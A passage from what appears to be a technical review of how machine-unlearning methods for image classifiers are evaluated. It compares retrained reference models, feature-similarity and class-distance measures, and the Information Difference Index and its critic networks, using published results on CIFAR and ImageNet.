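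A "detected" result does not mean that the network still retains the class. SCRUB failed all six diagnostics, yet a linear probe recovered 46.0% of the airplanes from its features, about the same as the 45.1% recovered from a retrained network's. The probe recovered 74.7% from the features of Amnesiac, which had a far lower CKA. A network can also fall outside the interval by being too similar to the retrained networks. If ten retrained networks all have a CKA of 0.80 with one another, joining their features with equal weight gives a representation whose CKA with each is 0.91, well above the interval, even though none of the ten was trained on airplanes.

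The study also checks its calibration with only one held-out network, which is not enough to estimate how often the procedure would wrongly flag a valid one. The check could be extended by leaving out each of the ten networks in turn. Outside CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the study compares each method with only one retrained model, so its results for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes), ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer have no intervals.

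How much retrained networks differ also depends on the similarity measure. The experimenters repeated the comparison with SVCCA, an older measure that first reduces each network's features to their main directions. The held-out retrained network scored lower than under CKA, which made the unlearned networks look closer to the retraining standard. Other properties also vary between seeds. When the experimenters tried to teach the class back from five images, seven of the ten retrained networks relearned it.

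### Comparing across seeds or fixing the seed

*AI Engram* accounts for differences between seeds with less computation. It runs each unlearning method with five seeds and trains an original and a retrained network for each seed. To score retraining itself, it compares retrained networks from different seeds, so the score falls short of a perfect 1. It likewise compares original networks from different seeds. This gives a realistic ceiling, but without an interval around it.

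Differences between retrained networks set a practical ceiling even for accuracy scores. The paper uses a score called Tug-of-War, which, like AGL, multiplies together measures of how closely two networks' accuracies agree. Retrained networks scored 0.999 against one another on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100. One setting of the paper's method, which subtracts from each layer's weights the part most tied to the forgotten class, scored 0.988 on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR-100 scores are too close to rank, so the higher one doesn't mean that the method matches retraining better than retrained networks match one another.

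In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) try to remove seed variation instead of measuring it. They give the original and retrained networks the same seed and train on all the data at once, so batch order does not vary. Most of their tests use tabular data, such as census or medical records, and delete 1%, 5% or 10% of the records at random. Their main score is the average cosine similarity between the unlearned and retrained networks on the deleted records, minus the median similarity on the kept ones. A score of zero means the two networks are as similar on the deleted records as on the kept ones.

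With 5% of the records deleted, the four main methods had tiny but consistently negative scores, between −0.0010 and −0.0020. When Cosma and Finke trained in small batches, as nearly everyone does with image classifiers, three of the four scores turned positive and grew to four to six times their earlier size. The random order of the batches had hidden the effect. Cosma and Finke also checked 45 pairs of retrained networks per dataset and found scores centred on zero. But those pairs had different seeds, while the measurement compares networks with the same seed, so the check does not fully test the design. Fixing the seed seems to work only where little other randomness remains, so it is a poor substitute for retraining several models in class unlearning.

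### Whether retraining is the right target

All of this assumes that an unlearned network should resemble retrained ones internally. Zhao and colleagues reject that assumption because of their vision transformers' accuracy scores. When they replaced forget accuracy with a membership inference attack, the match with retraining was weaker, and NegGrad+'s score fell from 0.93 to 0.84 on ViT-Small and from 0.98 to 0.90 on Swin-Tiny. Their CKA comparison also gives no interval for pairs of retrained transformers, so it's unclear how much closer an unlearned model could have come.

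In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) give a different argument against using retrain equivalence as the target. Their theorem is narrower than the title suggests, since it concerns "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, and models trained in stages on one dataset after another. Retrain equivalence here means that the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on test data is no more than a small tolerance ε.

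The proof uses linear regression with more weights than data. Train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. The two end up with slightly different weights, θ_AB and θ_BA. Now run gradient ascent on the same forget set for both. The correct answers in the forget set enter both updates identically and cancel when one model is subtracted from the other, which leaves

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

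where Δ₀ is the initial difference in weights, Δ_t the difference after t steps, η the step size, I the identity matrix and X the table of k forget-set inputs. Every step stretches the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. If one weight differs by 0.1 and each step stretches the gap by 10%, it reaches 11.7 after 50 steps. The predictions drift apart exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of the two models can be within ε of a given retrained model. A method that ignores the training history cannot know which.

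Practical unlearning stops long before 50 such steps would matter, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four orders, then unlearned one dataset, a set of refusals to unsafe requests. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 when the model had been trained on them first, but by only 0.18 when it had been trained on them last. The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points across the orders.

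For class unlearning, Yu and colleagues' result is more a warning about gradient ascent than an objection to retraining as a standard. They exclude methods that use the retain set, such as fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, and their result concerns training in stages, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trains on all its classes together. In the linear model, however, the algebra also applies to any two starting points whose predictions differ on the forget set, including two that differ only in their seed. Gradient ascent may therefore produce models that vary more than retrained ones do, so a fair comparison would need several unlearned models as well as several retrained ones.

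Which retrained models to use as references depends on whether the goal is untraining or unlearning, a distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw. If the forget set holds every airplane, the references are the same for both. If it holds only 500 of the 5,000, the references for untraining are models trained on the other 4,500, while the references for unlearning the whole concept are models that never trained on an airplane. The two groups would give different intervals, so a network could fall inside one and outside the other. Triantafillou and colleagues write that it is still an open question how many of the airplanes a method needs before it can remove the concept.

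Defenders of retraining as the standard reply that they use it for diagnosis, not as a template that every system must copy. *Erased, but Not Gone* calls its use of retraining "comparative rather than absolute" and accepts that other notions of forgetting may be valid. It also responds to the objection that retraining takes too much computing time, reporting that its ten reference networks took 3,519 seconds in total on one graphics processor and served for all seven methods. This argument is much weaker for larger networks. Kim and colleagues needed 4,666.7 minutes for one ImageNet network, so ten would take more than a month at that rate. For language models, *Erased, but Not Gone* suggests repeating only the fine-tuning from a released base model, which works for data used in fine-tuning but not for anything in the original training data.

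The comparison is sound as a diagnosis, and Zhao and colleagues' results do not contradict it, because a measured difference need not be a failure. *Erased, but Not Gone* goes further and calls the differences a "hidden failure mode", but a method that makes the class unrecognisable should land outside the interval.

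## Distances between classes in feature space

Linear CKA computed only on airplane images cannot show whether their features have moved onto those of ships, because centring removes the features' average position. A class-distance index directly measures that position relative to other classes. It needs only one network's features and the class labels, although judging whether the value is right requires a retrained model for comparison.

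### Centres, spread and their ratio

The centre of a class is the average feature vector of its images. The simplest index is the distance from the forgotten class's centre to the nearest centre of a kept class. This distance means little on its own, because doubling every feature and halving the head's weights doubles every distance without changing any class score. Dividing it by the spread, the typical distance of an image from its own class's centre, cancels the scale. Several common measures are variants of this ratio.

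| Measure | Calculation | Well-separated classes give |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-to-spread ratio | distance to the nearest kept centre / spread | a high value |
| Fisher ratio, two classes | squared distance between centres / sum of the two variances | a high value |
| Silhouette of one image | (b − a) / max(a, b) | a value near 1 |
| Neural-collapse measure NC1 | tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C | a value near 0 |

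In the silhouette, a is the image's average distance to the rest of its own class, and b is its average distance to the nearest other class. In NC1, Σ_W is the covariance matrix within classes, Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix of the C class centres, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. NC1 averages over all the classes, so a change in one class out of a hundred hardly affects it.

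None of the works discussed here defines an "inter-class distance index". The abbreviation IDI already stands for the Information Difference Index of Jeon and colleagues, which estimates mutual information. *Erase at the Core* uses IDI in the same sense, so a distance measure needs another name.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a ratio of this kind behaves. Suppose the airplanes' distance-to-spread ratio is 10 in the original model and 1 in a retrained one. A rescaled score puts the retrained model at 0 and the original at 1:

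score = (ratio − retrained ratio) / (original ratio − retrained ratio)

| Model | Ratio | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0 |
| Head-only forgetting | 10 | 1 |
| Airplanes merged completely with ships | 0 | −0.11 |

The score detects head-only forgetting, which accuracy misses. It is much less sensitive when the classes are closer together than in the retrained model. A ratio cannot fall below zero, so even complete merging scores only −0.11. The Fisher ratio makes this worse because it squares the distance. With equal spreads, the Fisher ratio would be 50 for the original model and 0.5 for the retrained one, and complete merging would score −0.01.

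### A simplex with one corner removed

Neural collapse in a CIFAR-10 network spreads the ten class centres evenly around their overall mean. They form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron to more dimensions. If each centre is at distance 1 from that mean, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/9, and they are 1.49 apart.

Le and colleagues prove that deleting one corner's direction, as POUR-P does, leaves a regular simplex with one fewer corner. Let v be the airplane direction. Every kept centre has a component of −1/9 along v, so removing that component adds v/9 to each. The dot product of two kept centres becomes −1/9 − 1/81 = −10/81, and their squared lengths become 80/81. Their cosine is therefore −1/8, the value for a regular simplex with nine corners. Since all nine kept centres had the same component along v, removing it does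 not change the distances between them.

The airplane centre moves to zero, 0.99 from every kept centre, so its distance to the nearest kept class falls by only a third. The head now gives airplane images nearly the same score for every kept class, but tightly clustered airplanes still occupy a separate region in the middle of the other nine classes. A nearest-centre rule with a tenth centre at zero would find them, but a single flat boundary would not separate them from the other classes, which surround them.

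Le and colleagues call the projection provably optimal. Their theorem assumes complete neural collapse and classes that scatter equally in all directions. Under those conditions, the kept classes match those of a retrained network up to rotation and scaling, but the forgotten class need not. For example, a retrained network usually labels an automobile a truck, so it does not place automobiles equally close to every kept class.

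Le and colleagues report, as evidence for neural collapse in practice, that the average angle between rows of the head is almost exactly the simplex angle. This is a weak check because equal-length vectors that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/(C − 1) however unevenly they are spaced. The spread of the angles therefore matters more than their average.

Other methods estimate the direction to remove differently. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* first averages each image's features with those of its nearest neighbours, eight by default, so that unusual images have less influence on the class centre. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) use only the part of the forgotten class's centre that no weighted sum of the kept classes' centres can reproduce. Their method, DAMP, makes the next layer's weights less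 sensitive to that part, with stronger edits in deeper layers. DAMP has to measure the centres from zero. If the centres were the corners of a simplex and were measured from their overall mean, they would sum to zero, so the kept centres would reproduce the forgotten one exactly and leave nothing to remove.

Class separation also appears in a bound that Le and colleagues derive for the difference between an unlearned and a retrained model. Let P and Q be the distributions of features in the two models, and let K be a distance between distributions. In the appendix's version of the bound,

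K(P, Q) ≤ |α − β| Δ + β K(Pᵤ, Qᵤ) + (1 − β) K(Pₖ, Qₖ)

Here α and β are the shares of images that the unlearned and retrained models, respectively, label "airplane". The subscript u marks the features of those images, and k marks the features of all the others. Δ = K(Pᵤ, Pₖ) is the class separation. The retrained model labels no image "airplane", so β is zero and the bound reduces to αΔ + K(Pₖ, Qₖ). The main text instead computes Δ from the retrained model, but under this reading Δ is then undefined because no images have that label.

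Le and colleagues use the separation term to explain why methods given only the forget set do worse on CIFAR-100. They argue that widely separated classes give such methods a clearer signal early on, and that CIFAR-100 classes overlap more. This explanation is plausible, but an upper bound does not establish it. The term is also no use for evaluation, because once forget accuracy reaches zero on the measured images, α is zero and the term vanishes, even if the encoder has not changed.

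### Where a retrained model puts the unseen class

Most of the published evidence on this question consists of t-SNE plots, which arrange images in two dimensions so that those with similar features tend to end up close together. In Jeon and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10, the forgotten class forms a compact cluster in the original network but is scattered across several other clusters in the retrained network. Gradient ascent scatters the class similarly, while random labelling and SalUn leave it looking much as it did in the original. Jeon and colleagues interpret the scatter as a sign that the retrained network cannot easily extract coherent information about the class.

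A class that looks scattered in a two-dimensional plot can still be fairly easy to separate in the full 512-dimensional feature space. In Gao and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 networks, linear probes recovered most of the forgotten class, and even assigning each image to the nearest class centre recovered 47.06%. These are not the networks in the plots, but the dataset and architecture are the same.

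Ten equally distant points need nine dimensions, and a plane can hold only three such points, so any two-dimensional map of a collapsed ten-class network must distort most of the distances between classes. t-SNE prioritises close neighbours, which makes the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them unreliable. The layout also depends on the settings and the random seed. The supplement to *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* therefore treats t-SNE as a qualitative aid and relies on tables of similarities between images for its main evidence.

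That caution applies both to the plot in *One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates that forgotten classes remain separable after unlearning, and to the plots Le and colleagues use to show that their method resembles retraining. Separate clusters in a plot are a good reason to measure the features, but overlap is poor evidence that the information has gone.

The unseen class seems to cluster better when the network keeps more classes. With one class removed, Gao and colleagues' nearest-centre figure is 47.06% on CIFAR-10, 70.40% on CIFAR-100 and 71.20% on TinyImageNet. Removing 10 classes from CIFAR-100 lowers it to 43.18%, and removing 20 from TinyImageNet lowers it to 44.30%. These results fit Kim and colleagues' argument that related classes can preserve much of the same knowledge. No single ratio can therefore serve as the target for every dataset.

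### When Euclidean and cosine distances disagree

In *DISCERN*, Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) measured distances for two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S) and two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits). For each class they computed cohesion, the average distance between two images of the class, and separation, the average distance between its images and those of the nearest kept class. They used both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vectors, and pooled the results of seven unlearning methods.

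Compared with the original model, unlearning moved the forgotten class closer to its nearest kept class in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset by Euclidean distance, and in 10 by cosine distance. Part of this was a general contraction, since the kept classes also moved closer to one another (in 10 combinations by Euclidean distance and 11 by cosine), as did classes from another dataset that the networks had never trained on (9 and 11). But the forgotten class often moved further than the rest. For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, its separation fell by 8.30, compared with 2.54 for the kept classes.

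The comparison with retrained models is less clear. The table shows how much the forgotten class's separation changes on CIFAR-10. A positive number means the class lies further from its nearest kept class than in the reference model.

| Network | Euclidean, against original | Euclidean, against retrained | Cosine, against original | Cosine, against retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.39 | +4.03 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
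| EfficientNetV2-S | −7.60 | −2.68 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Swin-T | −29.43 | −9.26 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | −8.30 | +1.37 | −0.27 | +0.16 |

Measured by cosine distance, unlearning left the forgotten class too far from its nearest kept class in all four networks. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations, and none showed the opposite. Measured by Euclidean distance, the class was significantly too close in five combinations and too far in four. Someone who evaluated Swin-T with Euclidean distance alone might conclude that the methods had gone beyond retraining, but by cosine distance they appear not to have gone far enough.

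One likely cause is that this separation averages over pairs of images rather than comparing class centres. The average squared Euclidean distance between two classes equals the squared distance between their centres plus both variances, so a tighter cluster looks closer to its neighbours even if its centre doesn't move. In Swin-T on CIFAR-10, two images of the forgotten class were on average 14.6 closer together than in the retrained model, which could account for much of the 9.26 in the table. Dividing separation by spread would help to distinguish a tighter cluster from a shift in its centre.

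Subtracting the two cosine columns gives an estimate of the effect of retraining, but only a rough one, because Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues removed outliers separately for each comparison. For ViT-B/16, retraining raised the forgotten class's cosine similarity to the nearest kept class by about 0.43, while the typical unlearning method raised it by 0.27, or 63% as much. The share is also 63% for Swin-T, 57% for EfficientNetV2-S and 46% for ResNet-18. These figures pool the unlearning methods, so they do not show which ones came closest to retraining.

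Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues also write that unlearning consistently concentrates the forgotten class in transformers and tends to disperse it in convolutional networks. Euclidean and cosine distances both support the claim about transformers when the unlearned models are compared with retrained ones. Compared with the original model, however, Swin-T's forgotten class became tighter by Euclidean distance but slightly more dispersed by cosine distance on all three datasets.

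Neither distance is right for every network. The transformers' features lie approximately on a sphere, with each class clustered around one direction, which favours cosine distance. But the head multiplies feature vectors by its weights, so their lengths affect the class scores, and cosine distance ignores length. An evaluator should report both distances unless they have a reason, settled in advance, to prefer one.

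### Similar classes and misleading centres

The nearest kept class also affects the result. If trucks remain in the retain set, automobiles may lie close to them in both the original and the retrained model. If the ratios were 3.0 and 2.5, for example, the two ends of the rescaled score would be only 0.5 apart, and ordinary variation between seeds could span much of that gap. Two models can also have the same minimum distance but different nearest classes. An unlearned network might place automobiles as close to horses as the retrained one places them to trucks.

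A full list of distances avoids this second problem because it records which classes the forgotten images lie near, as well as how near they are. *CoUn* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method based on contrastive learning, averages the distance from forgotten images of each class to every kept centre, then normalises the results to compare models. It reports that trucks lie closer to semantically similar classes in its unlearned model than under competing methods, and that the distances are nearer to the retrained model's.

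A class's centre can also misrepresent the class when it has several clusters. Suppose the airplane class contains equal numbers of airliners, tightly clustered around (−5, 0), and biplanes, tightly clustered around (5, 0), while ships are tightly clustered around (0, 0). The airplane and ship centres are then the same, so the distance between them is zero, although no airplane is near a ship. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which also describes each class by its mean, may not suit classes with several clusters or very uneven spread.

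A very small spread causes the opposite problem. Jung and colleagues' One-Point Contraction pulls the features of all forgotten images towards zero. If those images come from one class and the kept clusters lie away from zero, the forgotten class's spread almost vanishes and its distance-to-spread ratio becomes very large. The method may well achieve its aim of making forgotten images indistinguishable from one another, but the ratio measures how separate the class as a whole is from the kept ones, and that separation may have increased. Anyone using such a ratio should publish the distance and the spread alongside it.

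### Alignment with the head and selectivity by layer

Two further measures address questions that distances between classes leave open. The first compares the class centre with the head. Gao and colleagues calculate

NC3 = ‖ wₖ/‖wₖ‖ − (μₖ − μ_G)/‖μₖ − μ_G‖ ‖

where wₖ is the head's row for class k, μₖ is the class centre and μ_G is the average of all the centres. NC3 is 0 if the row points towards its class and 2 if it points directly away. After unlearning one CIFAR-10 class, NC3 rose for that class and stayed largely unchanged for the others. In the idealised solution described earlier, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, it would be 2 for the forgotten class and 0.11 for a kept one.

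To test how much this misalignment contributes, Gao and colleagues tied each row of the head to its class centre during unlearning, which kept the two aligned. Random labelling then left a forget accuracy of 80.70%, compared with 0% without this constraint. UNSIR, which damages the features more, left 12.91%, compared with 0.48%. Most of random labelling's apparent success on this dataset evidently depended on the misalignment.

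NC3 does not use the head's offsets, so it misses the simplest kind of head-only forgetting. Setting the airplane offset to minus infinity leaves the airplane row perfectly aligned. Hatami and colleagues therefore inspect the offsets too. In a five-layer convolutional network, shifting the frog offset by 5.5 cut accuracy on frogs to about 19% while accuracy on the kept classes stayed around 90%. But a strongly negative offset does not prove that forgetting is superficial, because retraining without a class also lowers that class's offset.

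The second measure, layer-wise selectivity, uses linear probes rather than distances. For each layer, Hatami and colleagues define it as

selectivity = (AUC before − AUC after) − (accuracy before − accuracy after)

The AUC measures how well a linear classifier separates forgotten from kept images, as the probability that it ranks a random forgotten image above a random kept one. "Accuracy" refers to a classifier for the kept classes only, and "before" refers to the original model. Head-only forgetting scores exactly zero at every layer because it leaves the features unchanged. A negative score means the kept classes lost more than the forgotten class did.

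In a test that removed cats and dogs from the five-layer network, most existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity, and DAMP came closer to the retrained model. Comparing layers is useful because a trace of the forgotten class matters less in the early layers, which detect edges and textures that many classes share, than in the last layers.

Selectivity combines two changes that should be reported separately. A method scores 7 if it lowers the AUC by 9 points and kept-class accuracy by 2, but also if it lowers them by 27 and 20, which is ten times as much damage to the kept classes. A higher score also always counts as better, so telling whether a method has removed too little or too much requires comparing its selectivity with the retrained model's at the same layer.

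## The Information Difference Index

The Information Difference Index (IDI) estimates how well an image's features predict whether the image belongs to the forget set, then places the unlearned model on a scale between the retrained model and the original. It avoids choosing a distance, which is useful because two reasonable distances can disagree about how close a class lies to its neighbours, and a class can lie close to them and still be easy to pick out. Jeon and colleagues proposed the index because head distillation passed the usual output tests even though it left the encoder unchanged.

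### Information about a yes-or-no label

Pick an image at random. Let Y be 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not, and let Z be its features at some layer. The mutual information between the two is

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures the uncertainty about Y before the features Z are known. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the images are airplanes, H(Y) is ln 2, or 0.693. The mutual information is also 0.693 if the features identify every airplane, because no uncertainty remains, and zero if the features are unrelated to airplanes.

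The maximum, H(Y), depends on the mix of images. It is 0.325 when one image in ten is an airplane, as in CIFAR-10, and 0.056 when one in a hundred is. Raw values are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same mix.

A network computes each layer from the one before, so later layers can lose information about Y but cannot regain it. The original network has to keep airplanes distinguishable right up to the head, while the later layers of a network retrained without them can drop whatever does not help with the other nine classes. This fits the estimates of Jeon and colleagues, who found almost no difference between the original and retrained networks in the early layers and the largest differences near the end.

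### Training a critic at each block

Computing I(Z; Y) directly would require the full probability distribution of hundreds of features, which nobody has. Jeon and colleagues estimate it by training an auxiliary network, called a critic, separately for each layer they examine:

1. Freeze the network up to that layer.
2. Give all the later encoder layers new random weights, and add a linear layer that turns their output into a vector f(z) of fixed length.
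3. Create two trainable vectors of the same length, g(1) for the forget set and g(0) for the retain set.
4. Train f and g on images from both sets to make the InfoNCE score as high as possible.

For a batch of K images, the score is

InfoNCE = (1/K) Σₖ ln [ exp(f(zₖ) · g(yₖ)) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp(f(zₖ) · g(yⱼ))) ]

The numerator is large when an image's vector matches the vector for its own label. The denominator averages the same quantity over the labels of all images in the batch. In theory, the best possible critic's score equals the mutual information, and any other critic's score falls below it.

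With a yes-or-no label, the formula reduces to something more familiar. Let p be the share of forget-set images in the batch. The critic is then a classifier that gives "forget set" the probability

q(1 | z) = p · exp(f(z) · g(1)) / [p · exp(f(z) · g(1)) + (1 − p) · exp(f(z) · g(0))]

and the InfoNCE score is H(Y) minus this classifier's average cross-entropy loss, the ordinary training loss for classifiers. The estimate is thus the improvement over guessing from the proportions alone. If half the images are airplanes and the critic gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 every time, its loss is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588.

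After the last encoder layer, there are no layers left to reinitialise, so only the added linear layer is trainable and the critic is a linear probe with two classes, "forgotten" and "kept". At earlier layers, the critic is a stronger, non-linear probe.

Jeon and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, recording such a classifier's accuracy instead of its InfoNCE score. The accuracy curves had much the same shape, but the gap between the original and retrained networks was small. Cross-entropy also depends on the classifier's confidence, so it can distinguish two encoders even when their classifiers give almost the same number of correct answers.

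The index adds up the differences from the retrained model over the chosen layers and divides by the same sum for the original model:

IDI = Σ [I(unlearned) − I(retrained)] / Σ [I(original) − I(retrained)]

The retrained model therefore scores 0 and the original scores 1. Because the early layers differ little, the published results use only the last two blocks (short groups of layers) of ResNet-18 and the last three of ResNet-50. The calculation takes less than five minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

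### A worked example

These invented estimates come from three layers, on a sample in which half the images are airplanes.

| Layer | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Original − retrained | Unlearned − retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The IDI is 0.07 / 0.30 = 0.23, which means the unlearned model has kept 23% of the *extra* information about airplanes that the original has over the retrained model. It has kept a much larger share of the total information. At the third layer, it has 0.50, which is 77% of the original's 0.65, and even the retrained model has 0.45.

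The third layer accounts for two thirds of the denominator, so it largely determines the result. Adding up the layers can also hide errors of opposite sign. A model with estimates of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.37 at the three layers would have a surplus of 0.08 at the second and a shortfall of 0.08 at the third, and its IDI would be exactly 0, so the estimates for each layer should accompany the index.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

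Jeon and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their "gradient ascent" also trains on the retain set, so it corresponds to NegGrad+.

| Method | CIFAR-10 forget accuracy | CIFAR-10 IDI | ImageNet forget accuracy | ImageNet IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 0.00% | 1.000 | 0.00% | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.01% | 0.936 | 10.33% | 0.343 |
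| Random labelling | 0.07% | 0.830 | 0.04% | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.671 | 0.00% | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00% | 0.334 | 0.00% | 0.328 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | −0.056 | 0.72% | 0.517 |
| CF-10 | 0.00% | −0.060 | 0.00% | 0.608 |
| COLA | 0.00% | 0.010 | 0.00% | 0.040 |

On CIFAR-10, all eight methods have essentially the same forget accuracy, but their IDI ranges from slightly below 0 up to 1. A negative value means that the features carry less information about the class than the retrained model's. Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it leaves the encoder unchanged. The index broadly agrees with how much of the class a new head can recover after training on 2% of the data.

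The two measures can also differ in the other direction. On ImageNet, a model unlearned with SalUn still correctly classifies about a tenth of the forgotten images, while one unlearned with random labelling correctly classifies almost none. Yet random labelling leaves about three times as much excess information in the encoder.

Random labelling scores 1.002, which is no lower than a network that has forgotten nothing. Bad-T, which trains a network to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set, scores even higher, at 1.014 on CIFAR-10 and 1.152 on ImageNet. This is probably because both methods train the network to give special outputs for images in the forget set. To produce those outputs, the encoder has to tell these images apart from the rest, so the training may reinforce the distinction it should remove.

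An IDI value applies to one method with one set of settings on one network. SCRUB looks nearly perfect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but it leaves half the excess information on ImageNet and scores 0.907 on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning does much better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Settings can affect the IDI as much as the choice of method does. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned a network at five times their usual learning rate, to serve as a substitute for the retrained model. Its IDI, worked out from the scores they give for other methods, is about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.671. On CIFAR-100 it is about 0.25, against 0.610. The higher rate probably reduces test accuracy somewhat, since they remark that fine-tuning does not usually remove all the information while preserving test accuracy. But they chose the older methods' settings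 by forget accuracy and test accuracy, not by IDI. The table therefore compares methods as researchers ordinarily tune them, and some could probably reach a lower IDI.

### How COLA works

COLA, the method that Jeon and colleagues propose alongside the index, never trains on the forget set. Its collapse phase trains only the encoder, on the kept classes, with a supervised contrastive loss. For an image i with feature vector zᵢ and another image p of the same class, the loss is

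−ln [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

averaged over all such pairs in a batch. The sum runs over every other image in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Lowering the loss draws ships towards ships and pushes them away from trucks, so each kept class shrinks into a tight cluster.

No term in this loss involves airplanes. As the encoder rearranges its features for the other nine classes, nothing preserves what separated airplanes from them, so the airplane features move into the clusters of the kept classes. Jeon and colleagues prefer this to scattering the airplane features directly, which could harm the model's performance. The alignment phase then gives the head new random weights and trains the whole network on the kept classes as usual.

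COLA's test accuracy was close to that of the retrained model. It was 95.36% versus 95.64% on CIFAR-10, and 76.15% versus 75.88% on ImageNet. COLA took 4.91 minutes on CIFAR-10 and just under three hours on ImageNet, where retraining took about 44 hours.

Still, the procedure does not guarantee that the airplanes will merge with another class. A class that is not closely similar to any of the kept classes could remain a separate cluster between them without changing the loss. The evidence conflicts on whether the merging happens in practice.

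### COLA at 0.040 and at 0.867

COLA's IDI was 0.040 when it removed five ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. *Erase at the Core* reports an IDI of 0.867 for COLA when it removed 100 random classes, also from a ResNet-50. The paper's own method, EC, scored 0.051 in the same test, so a low score was possible.

The 0.867 is an absolute value, so the signed figure could have been −0.867, which would mean that COLA had removed far too much. That seems less likely, because an encoder that had lost so much more than retraining removes would probably have changed more. On the forgotten classes, COLA's features had a CKA of 0.89 with the original model's, slightly higher than the retrained model's 0.86. But CKA is too loosely tied to information about the class to settle the point.

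The obvious explanation is the number of classes. COLA relies on the forgotten classes falling into the kept clusters. On ImageNet, its collapse phase makes only one pass over the data, which may be enough for five classes but not for a hundred. Some other methods do get much worse as the forget set grows. When Jeon and colleagues increased the number of forgotten CIFAR-100 classes from five to twenty, SCRUB's IDI rose from 0.289 to 0.997 and CF-10's from 0.087 to 0.889.

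Jeon and colleagues measured COLA's Information Difference Index on CIFAR-100 as 0.044 with five classes removed and 0.007 with twenty. *Erase at the Core* measured 0.744 with ten. Jeon and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for those tests and *Erase at the Core* used a ResNet-50, but Jeon and colleagues also got 0.016 when they removed a single CIFAR-100 class from a ResNet-50. So the number of classes removed can't by itself explain the disagreement on CIFAR-100, and it may not fully explain the one on ImageNet.

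The training settings are a more likely explanation, at least for CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues trained COLA on that dataset for ten passes over the data in each phase, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the collapse. *Erase at the Core* lists a single configuration for COLA, with one collapse pass, two alignment passes and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If that configuration also applied to CIFAR-100, the collapse had a tenth of the learning rate and a tenth of the passes, which could easily have left the features of each class where they were.

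This explanation fails on ImageNet, where both studies used one collapse pass and two alignment passes, and *Erase at the Core* used the higher learning rate. Its settings also came from a search that scored each method on a combination of measures, including IDI. Some smaller differences could have contributed. *Erase at the Core* trained its original network for 182 passes instead of 90, trained the critic at three times the learning rate, and removed 20 times as many classes. Running COLA on 5, 20 and 100 ImageNet classes with the same critic, and publishing the signed values, would show how much the number of classes affects the result. So far, the 0.040 result covers only five classes and one set of networks.

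### The critic is part of the measurement

In practice, the index measures the label information that a critic network of a certain size can learn to extract from the features in a certain amount of training. It works only because the critic is limited in this way. If an encoder gives every image a different feature vector, the exact vector identifies the image and therefore its label. On any finite set of images, the exact mutual information I(Z; Y) would then equal H(Y) at every layer of all three models, and the index would be zero divided by zero.

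Each estimate is at best a lower bound, so the difference between two estimates is not a bound. Suppose the critic in the worked example misses 0.05 at the unlearned model's third layer, perhaps because the trace of the airplanes lies along a direction with very little variance. A better critic would have given an estimate of 0.55 there, and the IDI would have been 0.40 instead of 0.23. A low IDI therefore means that this critic detected little, and an attacker with more time might detect more.

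The estimates can also be too high. The lower bound holds only for images the critic did not train on. On its training images, a flexible critic can memorise which belong to the forget set, which pushes every estimate up towards H(Y) and narrows the gaps between models. A report should specify which images the estimates come from and describe the critic as fully as *Erase at the Core* does. That paper gives the batch size (512), the length of the vectors (128), the training time (five rounds of at most 800 steps) and both learning rates.

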